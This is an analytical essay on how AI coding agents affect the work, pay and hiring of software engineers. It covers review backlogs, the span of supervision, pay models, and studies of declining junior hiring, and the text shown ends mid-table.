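An engineer whose agents finish six tasks a day but who can review only five falls one task further behind every day. After 20 working days, the backlog is 20 tasks, or four days of reviewing. Backlogs also appear when the engineer has enough time on average, because work arrives unevenly. In a standard model of queues, where tasks arrive at random and review times vary widely,

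average wait = review time × *u* ÷ (1 − *u*)

where *u* is the share of time the reviewer is busy. The table shows the wait for a review that takes 20 minutes on average.

| Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average wait before review |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20 minutes |
| 80% | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| 90% | 3 hours |
| 95% | 6 hours 20 minutes |

A company that gives each engineer the full 60 ÷ *a* agents therefore leaves no slack, so anything unexpected causes a long queue. Work that waits is also harder to review, because the engineer has forgotten the details and other people may have changed the program since.

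The work of reviewing AI output often piles up with colleagues of the person who generated it. The longer review times that Farrag cites suggest this for code, and it also happens with other text. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. A Chinese-language article about the interviews, 虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), describes what staff call "Claude grenades", long documents that a heavy user of AI sends to colleagues, such as seven pages of instructions for the IT team. Sending one takes seconds, but each reader can need more than ten minutes to work out what it means, so six readers can spend over an hour in total.

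Some people stop reading AI output. One employee said in a group chat that they wouldn't read colleagues' AI emails. At another company, the chief investment officer found that an AI-generated financial forecast relied on outdated assumptions. These are anecdotes, but they fit what agent users report about code. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, only 56% said they read through the lines an agent had changed. The rest may have had good tests or been doing work that didn't matter much, but some were probably approving code that no person had read.

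The evidence on fatigue is thinner. Hochstein quotes the Anthropic study as saying that a break from managing agents usually means going to a meeting. That leaves little time to recover, but it doesn't show that tired supervisors miss more faults. Supervisors may also gradually lose the skill they need to check agents' work. According to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*, some staff interviewed in 2025 worried about this, fearing that easy output left too little time to learn. If they are right, an engineer who wrote code by hand for ten years may be able to supervise fewer agents safely five years later.

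### Signs that a span is too wide

Suppose an engineer who supervises five tasks a day takes on eight, and each extra task saves the company $500. The company gains $1,500 a day, but the engineer now reviews all eight tasks less carefully, including the original five. If a serious fault costs $10,000, the gain disappears once the chance of missing one on each task rises by 1.9 percentage points. If a fault costs $1 million, a rise of 0.019 points is enough, or one more missed fault in about 5,300 tasks. The engineer would take over two and a half years to supervise that many.

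Companies with a lot to lose therefore can't wait for faults before deciding that an engineer has too many agents to supervise. An earlier sign is how quickly the engineer approves changes. At 250 words a minute, a change of 2,000 words takes eight minutes to read, and code usually takes longer than prose. An engineer who approves it after one minute hasn't read all of it. A company can also pick an approved change at random and ask the engineer why it works and what else it affects. If the engineer has to ask the agent, they weren't really supervising it.

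Planting known faults gives a more direct measure. The engineers shouldn't know which tasks contain them. If an engineer finds nine out of ten when directing four agents but six out of ten when directing eight, the company can compare the cost of the missed faults with the value of the extra work. A few dozen faults would be enough to detect a large drop in the share found, but not a small one.

A review queue that grows for several weeks is a clear warning that engineers are supervising too many agents, as long as the company counts the hours of everyone who reviews, including people who don't use agents. The share of code reverted within 90 days is also worth tracking, but it reveals problems late. Agents waiting for an engineer are a weak sign because their time is so cheap.

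The simplest way to test whether an engineer has too many agents to supervise is to take some away. If the engineer goes from eight agents to six for two weeks and still finishes the same amount of sound work, the last two agents were only adding to the queue of work waiting for review.

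## Setting pay for engineers who supervise agents

An engineer who directs more agents doesn't necessarily earn more, because the same agents can lower the price of the work. If each agent finishes one task an hour, the engineer adds roughly this much an hour to the employer's income:

contribution = span × (price per task − token cost per task)

Suppose an engineer directs two agents that each complete one task. Customers pay $100 a task and each task uses $10 of tokens, so the engineer contributes 2 × $90, or $180. Better agents then let the engineer direct six, but rival companies have the same agents, and competition pushes the price down to $40. The engineer now gets through three times as much work but still contributes 6 × $30, or $180, and so is worth no more to the employer than before.

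The engineer's contribution rises only if the number of agents they direct grows by a larger factor than the margin (the price minus the token cost) shrinks. The table shows how many agents the engineer has to direct to keep the contribution at $180.

| Price per task | Margin after $10 of tokens | Agents needed |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $90 | 2 |
| $70 | $60 | 3 |
| $40 | $30 | 6 |
| $25 | $15 | 12 |
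| $16 | $6 | 30 |

As the price approaches the cost of tokens, even small price cuts take a larger share of the margin. Going from $25 to $16 cuts the price by 36% but the margin by 60%. If each agent needs at least two minutes of human judgement an hour, an engineer can direct at most 30 agents, so the contribution has to fall once the price drops below $16. Cheaper tokens would widen the margin again, at least until competition forced firms to pass that saving on to customers too.

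An employer can afford to pay an engineer at most what the engineer contributes. Actual pay may be much lower, depending on how many other people could do the same job.

### Knowing more than the agent

Luis Garicano's 2000 model of "knowledge hierarchies" has workers and experts like those in the model by Xu and colleagues. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds AI to Garicano's model.

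Problems in the model range from easy to hard, and a worker with knowledge *z* can solve a share *z* of them. The worker takes the rest to an expert. Each request uses a fraction *h* of the expert's time, whether or not the expert knows the answer. So

span = 1 ÷ (*h* × (1 − *z*))

If each worker meets one problem an hour and solves half of them alone, an expert who spends 15 minutes on each of the rest gives each worker an average of 7.5 minutes an hour. One expert can therefore help eight workers.

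An expert who can solve a share *s* of all problems earns the span multiplied by the difference between *s* and what each worker costs. When the workers are agents, the cost is the rent of the computing power. Ide and Talamàs assume there is always more work than people and agents can do, so an agent could produce *z* by working alone, and its rent rises to that level. This gives

supervisor's pay = (*s* − *z*) ÷ (*h* × (1 − *z*))

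The margin shrinks here because better agents cost more to rent. This has the same effect on the supervisor as the fall in price that shrank the margin in the opening example. The table assumes that a solved problem is worth $50 and a request takes 15 minutes.

| Problems the agent solves alone | Agents per supervisor | Hourly pay if the supervisor can solve 90% | Hourly pay if the supervisor can solve everything |
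|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | $160 | $200 |
| 70% | 13 | $133 | $200 |
| 80% | 20 | $100 | $200 |
| 85% | 27 | $67 | $200 |

An expert who can solve 90% of problems would earn $45 an hour working alone, so supervising pays more in every row. But the supervisor's pay falls with each improvement in the agents, because the share of problems that only the expert can solve shrinks faster than the span grows. Even a supervisor who can solve every problem gets no raise as the agents improve. If agents could solve 95% of problems, the 90% expert would be able to solve fewer than they can and would earn less than $47.50 an hour, the value of one agent's hourly output.

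Ide and Talamàs find that autonomous AI favours the most knowledgeable people. In their model, these people gain compared with a world without AI if helping takes little enough of their time and AI can't solve every problem. People who know exactly as much as the agents always lose, and the least knowledgeable gain only if the agents are good enough. If AI could solve every problem, the top experts would lose too.

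The results are very different for non-autonomous AI, which can advise people but can't do the work. Ide and Talamàs give GitHub Copilot as an example. This kind of AI favours the least knowledgeable because it helps them without competing for their routine work. It also can't earn anything alone, so in the model its advice is free. A junior who can solve 40% of problems would produce $20 an hour alone and $35 with an assistant that can solve 70%. An autonomous agent with the same knowledge has to stop its own work to help, so the junior would have to pay for its time and would keep only about $30. Early studies in which AI helped beginners most were mainly about assistants, so they are weak evidence of how agents will affect juniors' pay.

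The model's workers know when they are stuck, but a coding agent may hand in a wrong answer that looks right. The model therefore leaves out the time needed to check answers, which matters a lot in software. If the expert had to spend 15 minutes on every problem, the span would stay at four however good the agents were. With agents that solve 70% of problems, an expert who can solve 90% would then earn $40 an hour, less than they would earn working alone. Supervisors' pay may therefore depend more on how quickly they can check work than on how often agents get it right.

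Farach also uses the model, in which each worker needs a minimum amount of human judgement, to study pay gaps between managers. If all managers need the same minimum time per worker, the gap between more and less skilled managers widens while AI is improving but eventually closes. If one manager always needs two minutes an hour per worker and another needs four, the first ends up with a team twice as large. With 60% of income going to the team, the first manager would earn about 1.5 times as much as the second. The model assumes that managers receive a fixed share of their team's output, and real employers may not pay that way. Still, it suggests that mastering agents early could bring only a temporary advantage, and that a lasting one could come from making sound decisions quickly.

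### Losing the hard tasks or the easy ones

*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) explains pay by the tasks people still do after automation. It assumes that anyone who holds a job must be able to do all of its tasks that machines can't. When machines take over the easy tasks, the job consists mostly of hard ones and fewer people qualify, so pay rises and employment falls. If they take over the hardest tasks instead, more people qualify, so pay falls and employment rises.

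They tested this on 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018. Computers took over routine tasks from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks, with opposite results.

| Occupation | Workers in 1980 | Workers in 2018 | Hourly pay in 1980 | Hourly pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

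Basic bookkeeping was the easy part of an accounting clerk's job, and what remained was mostly solving problems. Inventory clerks instead lost the hard part of their job, such as calculating prices, and were left mostly with counting, weighing and stocking. In another example, Thompson told MIT Sloan that satellite navigation made taxi drivers' knowledge of the streets unnecessary, which led to lower pay and many more drivers.

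The number of accounting clerks may have fallen because clerks became so productive that fewer of them could do all the bookkeeping employers wanted. Autor and Thompson acknowledge this alternative to their own explanation, but they rule it out in their model by assuming that the price elasticity of demand is above one. Nobody knows whether this assumption is true of software.

Whether writing code is hard or easy depends on the engineer. In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Davis argues that tasks based on textbook knowledge are the expert part of a new graduate's job but the routine part of an experienced worker's. By taking over those tasks, agents could lower the value of a junior engineer's skills and raise the value of an experienced engineer's, though both have the same job title.

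This would benefit experienced engineers only while they keep the harder tasks, and agents already share much of the design work. People outside software occupations already do well with agents in single sessions. If they could also keep a program secure and working for years, the job would lose its hardest part, and engineers' pay would probably fall, as taxi drivers' pay did.

### What has happened to pay so far

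So far there is little sign of a general fall in pay, and no clear evidence of the large rise one would expect if employers were desperate for good supervisors.

#### Base pay

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) compare occupations more and less exposed to AI, using American payroll records that they have since extended to June 2026. They find little difference in base pay growth at any age, but a large difference in the employment of young workers. Among people who stayed with the same employer, real base pay grew somewhat more slowly in the more exposed occupations. Among new hires, starting pay rose slightly faster in those occupations for older workers, but there was no clear pattern for young ones.

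Software developers aged 22 to 25 are a partial exception. Their pay grew somewhat faster than older developers' pay after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, though the gap has since narrowed. Their average pay may have risen because companies employed fewer lower-paid young developers, not because anybody got a better offer. Suppose a company employs four young developers at $90,000 and one at $140,000, an average of $100,000. If it stops filling three of the $90,000 jobs, the average rises to $115,000 even though nobody got a raise.

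Advertised pay is similarly hard to interpret. Borri and colleagues studied whether companies more exposed to agents changed the salaries in their job advertisements after September 2025. For each standard deviation of extra exposure, advertised pay grew about 1% more over the first three months, after adjusting for industry and company characteristics, and 0.4% more over nine months. Only the three-month result was statistically significant, and only at the weak 10% level. The same companies cut back mostly on advertisements below senior level, which would raise the average salary even if the salary for each kind of job stayed the same. The data also cover all occupations and include only advertisements that state a salary.

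Evidence from the Dallas Fed is more encouraging for experienced people. Davis reports that average weekly wages in computer systems design rose 16.7% between autumn 2022 and the time of the study, compared with 7.5% nationally, while employment in the industry fell 5%. Davis also calculated the experience premium (the percentage gap between experienced and entry-level pay) for 205 occupations and found a median of 40%.

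| Experience premium in the occupation | Change in wage growth for each standard deviation of extra AI exposure |
|---|---|
| None | −0.28 percentage points |
| 40% (the median) | −0.05 points, not distinguishable from zero |
| High (the 90th percentile) | +0.2 points |

On these estimates, AI exposure lowers wage growth in occupations where the premium is below roughly 50% and raises it where the premium is higher. Davis concludes that returns to experience are rising in exposed occupations. But the analysis uses average pay in each occupation, so it doesn't show directly whether the gap between experienced and junior workers has widened. The effects are also small.

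The average effect can be small even when some workers gain or lose much more. Equitable Growth's *Workplace exposure to artificial intelligence is higher among U.S. workers* links a 1% increase in exposure to AI that automates tasks with 2.3% lower hourly wages, and the same increase in exposure to AI that helps people with 2.5% higher wages. Engineers may therefore fare very differently depending on whether their employer uses agents to extend what experienced staff can do or to replace staff.

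US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures give a better idea of what developers typically earn. The median for software developers was $135,980 a year in May 2025. The table compares that month's pay scale, from Wagedex's *Software developers*, with May 2024's, from bls-wages.pages.dev's *Software Developers salary*. Both sites reproduce the Bureau's data.

| Point on the pay scale | May 2024 | May 2025 | Rise |
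|---|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | $103,050 | $105,210 | 2.1% |
| Median | $133,080 | $135,980 | 2.2% |
| 75th percentile | $169,000 | $171,980 | 1.8% |
| 90th percentile | $211,450 | $214,670 | 1.5% |

The gap in base pay between the best-paid developers and the rest didn't widen that year. But most developers hadn't started using agents by May 2025, so these numbers are mainly useful as a baseline.

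ResumeGeni's *Software Engineer Salary Guide 2026* (2026) found a median advertised salary of $171,000 in July 2026, with the middle half of advertisements between $140,020 and $207,000. The company tracks only employers it considers top-rated, and only 16% of their advertisements gave a salary. The median is almost the same as the official 75th percentile from a year earlier, so it reflects what good employers offer rather than what most engineers earn.

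#### Shares and bonuses

Many technology companies pay engineers partly in shares and bonuses, which could change a lot without showing up in any of this evidence. The official figures leave out bonuses that aren't tied to production, and the payroll study records only base pay. It would record the same pay for two engineers with base salaries of $170,000, even if one also received $20,000 a year in shares and the other $200,000, which would make the second engineer's total pay almost twice the first's. If employers are rewarding their best supervisors of agents, they may well be doing it in shares, since a company can reduce next year's grant more easily than it can cut a salary.

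The value of shares also depends on the employer's success. An engineer at a fast-growing AI company may become rich while an equally good one at a bank doesn't, so gains from shares are a poor measure of an engineer's worth as a supervisor.

#### Pay for AI specialists

People who build AI models have different skills from people who supervise coding agents, and the model builders' pay can distort an industry's average. Suppose model builders make up 2% of an industry's staff and their pay rises from twice to five times what everyone else earns. Average pay in the industry goes up by about 6%, even though the other 98% of staff get no raise. The 16.7% rise in computer systems design is also an average, so it could be distorted in the same way, while a median would be much less affected.

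Supervising agents is fairly new work, and new work often pays well at first. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, which summarises research by Autor and others, attributes this wage premium to the scarcity of the expertise that new work needs. The premium for knowing how to direct agents could therefore shrink as more engineers learn how. Tacit knowledge of a particular program should stay scarce for longer.

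### Translators and accounting clerks

Many translators now correct machine translations instead of translating from scratch, work that clients underpay, according to *From Producing to Validating*.

A translator who charges 12 cents a word and translates 400 words an hour earns $48 an hour. If clients pay 5 cents a word for corrections, the translator has to correct 960 words an hour to earn as much. That may be possible when the machine translation is good, but when it is bad, the translator has to rewrite most of it at the lower rate. These numbers are illustrative, but the calculation is the same as at the start of the section, with words per hour in place of the span.

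Accounting clerks did much better. Software took over their routine bookkeeping, but employers didn't treat the clerks who remained as cheap proofreaders for it. Those clerks kept handling the problems the software couldn't, and hourly pay in the occupation rose by 39% over four decades. Part of that rise may have come from lower-paid clerks leaving the occupation, and about half a million jobs disappeared.

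The difference depends partly on how difficult the remaining work is, but more on whether the buyer can see that difficulty. Correcting a translation properly still takes a good knowledge of both languages, but a client who can't read the original can't tell a careful correction from a quick one and is likely to choose the cheaper translator. An accounting clerk's mistakes show up in the employer's own books and cost the employer money. Many translators are also freelancers who charge by the word, so clients can easily ask for a lower rate when a machine does the first draft.

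Engineers who supervise agents could end up in either position. An engineer employed by a company that would lose a lot from a fault is more like the accounting clerk, while a freelancer who checks agents' code for clients who can't judge it is more like the translator. Even employers don't always pay well for checking. Software testers, whose job is largely to find faults, had a median salary of $104,300 in May 2025, 23% less than developers. To earn more than developers used to, supervisors probably need to decide what to build and take responsibility for the result, as well as find mistakes.

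### Bargaining over the gains

Pay usually falls somewhere between what the engineer could earn elsewhere and what the engineer contributes. A simple way to write this is

pay = best alternative + bargaining share × (contribution − best alternative)

If an engineer contributes $180 an hour, could earn $100 elsewhere and splits the difference equally with the employer, the engineer gets $140. If agents make other jobs scarcer and the best alternative falls to $80, the engineer gets $130 for the same work. Weak hiring can therefore hold down the pay of people who still have jobs, even when agents make them more productive.

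Any effect on pay may take time to appear. Employers rarely cut the salaries of existing staff, so they often respond to lower demand by hiring fewer people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that base pay may have changed so little because wages adjust slowly. They also suggest that AI may have removed both expert and routine tasks, with opposite effects on pay. If slow adjustment is the reason, engineers cannot infer much from stable pay in 2026 about what they will earn in 2029.

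Engineers have more bargaining power when they are hard to replace. If only one engineer knows how a clinic's reminders affect its bills, replacing that person is risky. Replacing them becomes much easier once somebody has written this knowledge down for an agent. Companies therefore have good reason to ask for such notes, and engineers can reasonably want something in return, such as a bonus for documentation that others use.

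Experienced engineers who replace juniors with agents may also lose a discount on labor. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models juniors who accept lower wages to work with the most skilled experts, because they expect the training to raise their later earnings. Agents come with no such discount, so they have to be cheaper or more productive than juniors by enough to make up for it.

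The best time to bargain is often before prices fall. Suppose the engineer in the opening example starts directing six agents while customers still pay $70 a task. The contribution doubles from $180 to $360 and stays there until competition lowers the price to $40. An employer could reasonably refuse a permanent raise it couldn't afford later, but it could pay a bonus while the high margin lasts. A union or staff council could negotiate in advance a rule for sharing such gains, so that each engineer doesn't have to find out the margin and argue for a share alone.

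Paying a bonus for each approved task tempts engineers to skim the changes they review. If the bonus is $20, and reading a change carefully takes 15 minutes while skimming it takes five, a careful engineer earns $80 an hour in bonuses and a careless one earns $240. A bonus for directing more agents creates the same temptation. It is safer to pay a good salary and base any bonus on finished work that is still sound a few months later, though engineers shouldn't lose money over faults that no reasonable check would have found.

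### Giving workers shares

If agents shift income from engineers to company owners, engineers could recover some of it by becoming owners. Some American companies have employee stock ownership plans, in which a trust holds shares for the staff. In the 1970s, the Swedish trade union economist Rudolf Meidner proposed a more ambitious plan, in which large companies would issue new shares every year to funds that employees controlled collectively. Sweden introduced a much weaker version in the 1980s and abolished it in the early 1990s.

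An engineer whose pay falls by $30,000 a year would need $750,000 in shares that bring in 4% a year to make up the difference. Shares in the engineer's own employer are also risky, because a company in trouble may lay off its engineers just as its shares lose value.

The employer is also far from certain to make the profit. In the opening example, the price fell from $100 to $40, so customers gained rather than the software company. In the model by Ide and Talamàs, competition leaves firms with no profit, and the income that doesn't go to workers goes to the owners of computing power. Total labour income still rises in their model, but an engineer whose own pay fell would get nothing from owning shares in an ordinary software company. Shares in AI providers and chip makers would help more, if those companies kept their prices well above their costs.

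A fund that owns shares in many companies would be a better hedge, since nobody knows which companies will benefit most. It could also include people who never got a first engineering job, whom an employer's share plan can't help. But somebody has to pay for the shares. If companies must give new shares to the fund, existing shareholders bear the cost. If engineers buy the shares with part of their salary, they are only saving money they already earned.

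## Reading the hiring and employment data

US software listings on the job site Indeed were recently about 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level but almost 15% above their level in late February 2025, according to Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026). Neither figure is evidence of AI's effect on engineering jobs, though people can cite the fall to argue that AI has cut them or the rise to argue that it hasn't.

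To judge a claim that AI has cut jobs, readers need to know which workers it covers, what the comparison is, whether employers dismissed people or hired fewer, and what else changed at the same time. Suppose a company has 20 junior and 80 experienced engineers. Each year five juniors become experienced, five experienced engineers leave, and the company hires five new juniors. If it stops hiring juniors, after two years it will have 10 juniors and 80 experienced engineers. The number of juniors will have halved and the total will have fallen by 10%, but a researcher who counted only layoffs would find no effect, because the company hasn't dismissed anybody.

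### Young workers in American payroll data

Brynjolfsson and colleagues released a new version of their payroll study in August 2026. It uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for over 26 million American workers. The main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. The study divides occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, which depends on how many of their tasks a language model could speed up substantially. Software developers are in the most exposed group.

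Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The headline figure compares the two:

shortfall = 1 − (1 − 0.11) ÷ (1 + 0.10) = 19%

The number of young people in exposed jobs is 19% lower than it would be if it had grown as fast as in less exposed jobs. This gap was 15% in data up to July 2025, so it is still widening. The 19% does not mean that employment fell by that much. If employment in the less exposed jobs had stayed level, the gap would be only 11%.

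Experienced workers have no comparable gap. In the two most exposed groups, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10%. The gap among young workers came from hiring rather than layoffs, which should have increased departures from exposed jobs. After 2022, young people in the most exposed jobs became less likely to leave their employers, and their departure rate fell at least as much as the rate for young people in the least exposed jobs.

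The strongest sign that AI played a part is that employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly delegate tasks to AI, but not in those where they mostly work through tasks with it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found this using data on how people use Anthropic's Claude. Employment fell by about 10% for each standard deviation increase in delegation, and the effect was smaller for older workers. A general slump in office jobs wouldn't be expected to produce this pattern.

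#### Software developers by age

The study also tracks software developers separately in six age groups. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), which describes a monthly update of the same data, reports substantial declines among early-career developers. Tech Times UK, citing Stanford's 2026 AI Index, reports that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% from 2024. This figure differs from the 19% shortfall because it measures an actual fall in one occupation, while the shortfall compares many occupations with each other.

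Software jobs account for little of the shortfall. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out all computer occupations, the gap between the most and least exposed groups hardly changes. Age is also only a rough guide to experience. A 24-year-old may have been writing software professionally for several years, and a 35-year-old who has just changed careers is a junior engineer.

#### What happens after adjusting for education

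The study's main weakness is that exposed occupations employ many more graduates, and graduates may have had a bad few years for other reasons. The table shows how far young workers' employment growth in the most exposed group fell behind growth in the least exposed group, after different adjustments. It gives separate results for firms that have appeared in the data since 2018 and for the larger set that has appeared since 2021.

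| Adjustment | Gap, firms since 2018 (percentage points) | Gap, firms since 2021 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Working from home | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Share of graduates | 9.1 | 5.9, not distinguishable from zero |
| All three | 8.0, not distinguishable from zero | 5.1, not distinguishable from zero |

Adjusting for education removes half or more of the gap, but it may also remove part of AI's effect. If AI mainly replaces the codified knowledge that universities teach, it should do the most harm in occupations with many graduates, and the unadjusted gap is the better estimate. If the pandemic left recent graduates with weaker skills, the adjusted gap is better. These explanations are hard to separate in the data, because graduates make up no more than 35% of any occupation in the least exposed group. Brynjolfsson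 and colleagues therefore treat the two estimates as the ends of a range.

The gap from 2022 to 2024 is also much smaller in the American Community Survey, a national survey, than in ADP's payroll data. It is 2.2 percentage points in the survey, with an interval that includes zero, and 13.2 in the payroll data. ADP's clients include few very small firms, so some young people missing from its data may have found jobs at start-ups. But the two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points. Many software engineers work in those sectors, so the disagreement matters less for them than for the economy as a whole.

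Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write in *No Widespread Displacement*, their summary of the new version, that they can't yet answer definitively whether AI caused these changes. Answering that requires comparing similar firms that got AI at different times.

### What happened when firms adopted a coding assistant

A simple comparison between firms that use AI and firms that don't can support opposite conclusions. Raymond and Dillon show this with 5,414 multinational firms, some of which adopted GitHub Copilot. Relative to the other firms, technical hiring at the adopters was 10.1% lower after ChatGPT's release than before it, which suggests that AI destroys jobs. But the adopters' technical workforce was 6.7% larger, which suggests that AI creates them. Neither result isolates Copilot's effect, because the adopters had hired unusually fast in 2021, so their hiring had further to fall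 while their workforce stayed large.

Raymond and Dillon's solution uses the dates of contract reviews. All the firms already paid GitHub to store and manage their code, and each met regularly with GitHub to review the contract. A large firm can't easily buy new software between reviews, because its lawyers, security staff and purchasing managers all have to approve it. So when Copilot went on sale to companies in January 2023, firms with an early review could adopt it more easily than firms with a late one. The review dates were already fixed, so they shouldn't depend on how many engineers a firm planned to hire.

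A year after its review, a firm was 19.3 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than a similar firm still waiting for one. Its monthly technical hiring was 7.6% lower. Only some firms adopted because of the review, so the effect on those firms must be larger than 7.6%:

effect of adopting = effect of reaching a review ÷ extra share of firms that adopted

Raymond and Dillon calculate this in logarithms, where the 7.6% fall is −0.079. Dividing by 0.193 gives −0.41, a fall of about 34%. Their headline figure, which uses quarterly data, is a slightly smaller fall of 29%. That would reduce a typical firm's technical hires from about 55 a quarter to 39.

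The 29% figure is very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from a fall of 61% to a rise of 9%, so it includes zero. The 7.6% difference between reviewed and waiting firms is more certain, though its interval only just excludes zero.

#### Which engineers firms stopped hiring

Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40% at firms that adopted AI because of a review. Raymond and Dillon estimated a 15% fall for experienced software engineers but couldn't distinguish it from zero. Junior hiring fell in jobs that are mostly writing code, but not in jobs such as infrastructure or security engineering, where coding is a smaller part of the work. Adoption cut the junior share of hires in code-heavy jobs from 57% to 45%.

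Firms also became choosier about experienced engineers. Those they hired after a review had about 1.3 more years since their first degree, and the share with a master's or doctorate was 4.7 percentage points higher. Firms hired about 13% fewer experienced software engineers from outside but filled as many of these jobs internally as before. Experienced engineers already at these firms were therefore in a better position than those looking for work.

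The firms didn't respond with layoffs. Departures showed no clear change after a review, and the results rule out a rise of more than about 12%. Firms advertised 14% fewer technical jobs, but the advertisements stayed open about as long as before, so firms seem to have wanted fewer people rather than struggled to find them. For a firm with the sample average of 823 technical workers, the 7.6% fall in hiring means about 16 fewer hires over a year. That is 2% of its technical staff, which is hard to detect in a firm's headcount.

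#### Whether the review dates are a fair test

The calculation assumes that a contract review affects hiring only by leading firms to adopt Copilot. If reviews coincided with annual budget cuts, for example, the effect of the cuts would be mistaken for an effect of Copilot. Raymond and Dillon tested this assumption in several ways. They found that reviews before Copilot's launch had no effect on technical hiring, and that later reviews had no effect on the hiring of accountants, which a general hiring freeze should also have reduced. The fall in technical hiring began about five months after a review, which fits gradual adoption of Copilot better than a sudden budget decision.

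This makes it the best evidence of the three studies that AI caused a fall in junior hiring. But the data end in June 2025 and concern a coding assistant. Agents can do much more of a junior's work, so their effect could be larger and could extend to more senior engineers. The firms also average about 8,300 employees and 47 years in business. A young firm might respond to cheaper software by producing more of it and hiring more engineers. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

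### What happened after agents improved

Borri and colleagues study agents directly, using data that run to the summer of 2026. They had no record of which companies used agents, so they inferred each company's exposure from its share price. They count a company as more exposed if its shares tended to do better in the weeks when total agent use on OpenRouter grew fastest, after allowing for the movement of the whole stock market.

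Borri and colleagues compared this score with 34.8 million job advertisements from 1,784 listed companies. Their clearest test uses the release of Claude Code 2.0, a much more capable version of Anthropic's agent, on 29 September 2025. They fixed each company's score three days before the release and compared its advertisements after the release with those from July to September.

Over the next six months, the number of advertisements rose by about 1% at the least exposed quarter of companies and fell by about 6% at the most exposed quarter. The table shows how much lower growth in advertisements was for each extra standard deviation of exposure to agents, after adjusting for industry, company characteristics and exposure to AI in general.

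| Type of advertisement | Difference in growth over six months |
|---|---|
| All jobs | −4.2% |
| Below senior level | −4.5% |
| Senior | −0.4%, not distinguishable from zero |
| Up to five years of experience | −4.9% |
| Six or more years of experience | +1.5%, not distinguishable from zero |

An average company in the sample would place about 2,006 advertisements in six months, so the first row amounts to 82 fewer. The timing supports the idea that agents caused the drop. Advertising followed similar trends at more and less exposed companies before the release, and the more exposed ones advertised less in every month from October 2025 to June 2026.

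However, the results cover every occupation, from nurses to shop managers. The largest effect was in health care, where few jobs are in software. The results therefore can't show how far agents have cut the hiring of software engineers. Companies can also advertise less without hiring less, for example by filling more jobs through referrals.

The score is open to doubt, because a share price can rise alongside agent use for many reasons. Companies with high scores were later more likely to mention AI agents in their official reports, which suggests that the score captures something about agents. But the difference was small, at 1.4 percentage points for each standard deviation, and the score alone explains only about 1% of the variation in how companies' advertising changed.

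Together with Raymond and Dillon's results, this makes it likely that AI has reduced openings for less experienced people more than for experienced ones. The fall in the junior share of Anthropic's technical hires is consistent with that. There is still no test for agents and software engineers that is as good as the contract reviews.

### Other possible causes

The market for software engineers started to weaken before AI tools could have had much effect. According to Indeed's *2025 Tech Talent Report*, advertisements for technology jobs in the United States more than doubled by early 2022, then fell to 36% below their pre-pandemic level by July 2025. Raymond and Dillon find that technical hiring began to fall in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released and ten months before companies could buy Copilot.

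#### Interest rates and over-hiring

The US central bank also began raising interest rates in March 2022. Higher rates make it more expensive to pay engineers now for products that will earn money years later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, and the gap among young workers barely changed. But their measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may underestimate the effect on software. The better argument against interest rates as the explanation is that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked.

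Many technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and later corrected this. In the payroll data, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom, and the other 17 or so took the most exposed occupations below their starting level. A correction should have stopped at that level, which they reached around November 2022.

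#### Tax rules

From 2022 to 2024, American companies couldn't deduct all their research and development costs, including software development, in the year they spent the money. Suppose a company took in $1 million, spent all of it on developers and could deduct only a tenth in the first year. At a rate of 21%, it would owe $189,000 in tax on $900,000 of profit it didn't have. A law signed in July 2025 restored the full deduction for work done in the United States, starting with the 2025 tax year.

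Brynjolfsson and colleagues doubt that the tax change explains their results, because the gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations. That is a good defence of their general finding, but it doesn't show that the tax change had no effect on developers. The rule made both junior and experienced developers more expensive, so it can't easily explain why junior hiring fell more. The gap among young workers also kept widening after the full deduction returned.

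#### Remote work

Remote work is harder to dismiss as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring. According to a summary by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that the junior share of hiring fell in occupations exposed to AI, but that exposure to remote work can explain the fall. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could with payroll data and still found a link with AI. They think the results differ because the data differ. Occupations that people can do from home are often also ones that AI can help with, so separating the two effects may take better data than either team had.

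#### How much of the fall AI explains

Changes in interest rates and tax rules can't easily account for Raymond and Dillon's results, since those changes happened at the same time for firms with early and late reviews. But they could still explain most of the total fall in hiring. Among firms that never adopted Copilot, monthly hiring fell from 2.7% of the workforce to 1.8% between January 2022 and December 2024.

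Average technical hiring across the whole sample fell by 16.1 people per firm per quarter between 2022 and 2024. Raymond and Dillon estimate how much of the decline Copilot caused, under three assumptions.

| Assumption | Hires lost per firm per quarter | Share of the total fall |
|---|---|---|
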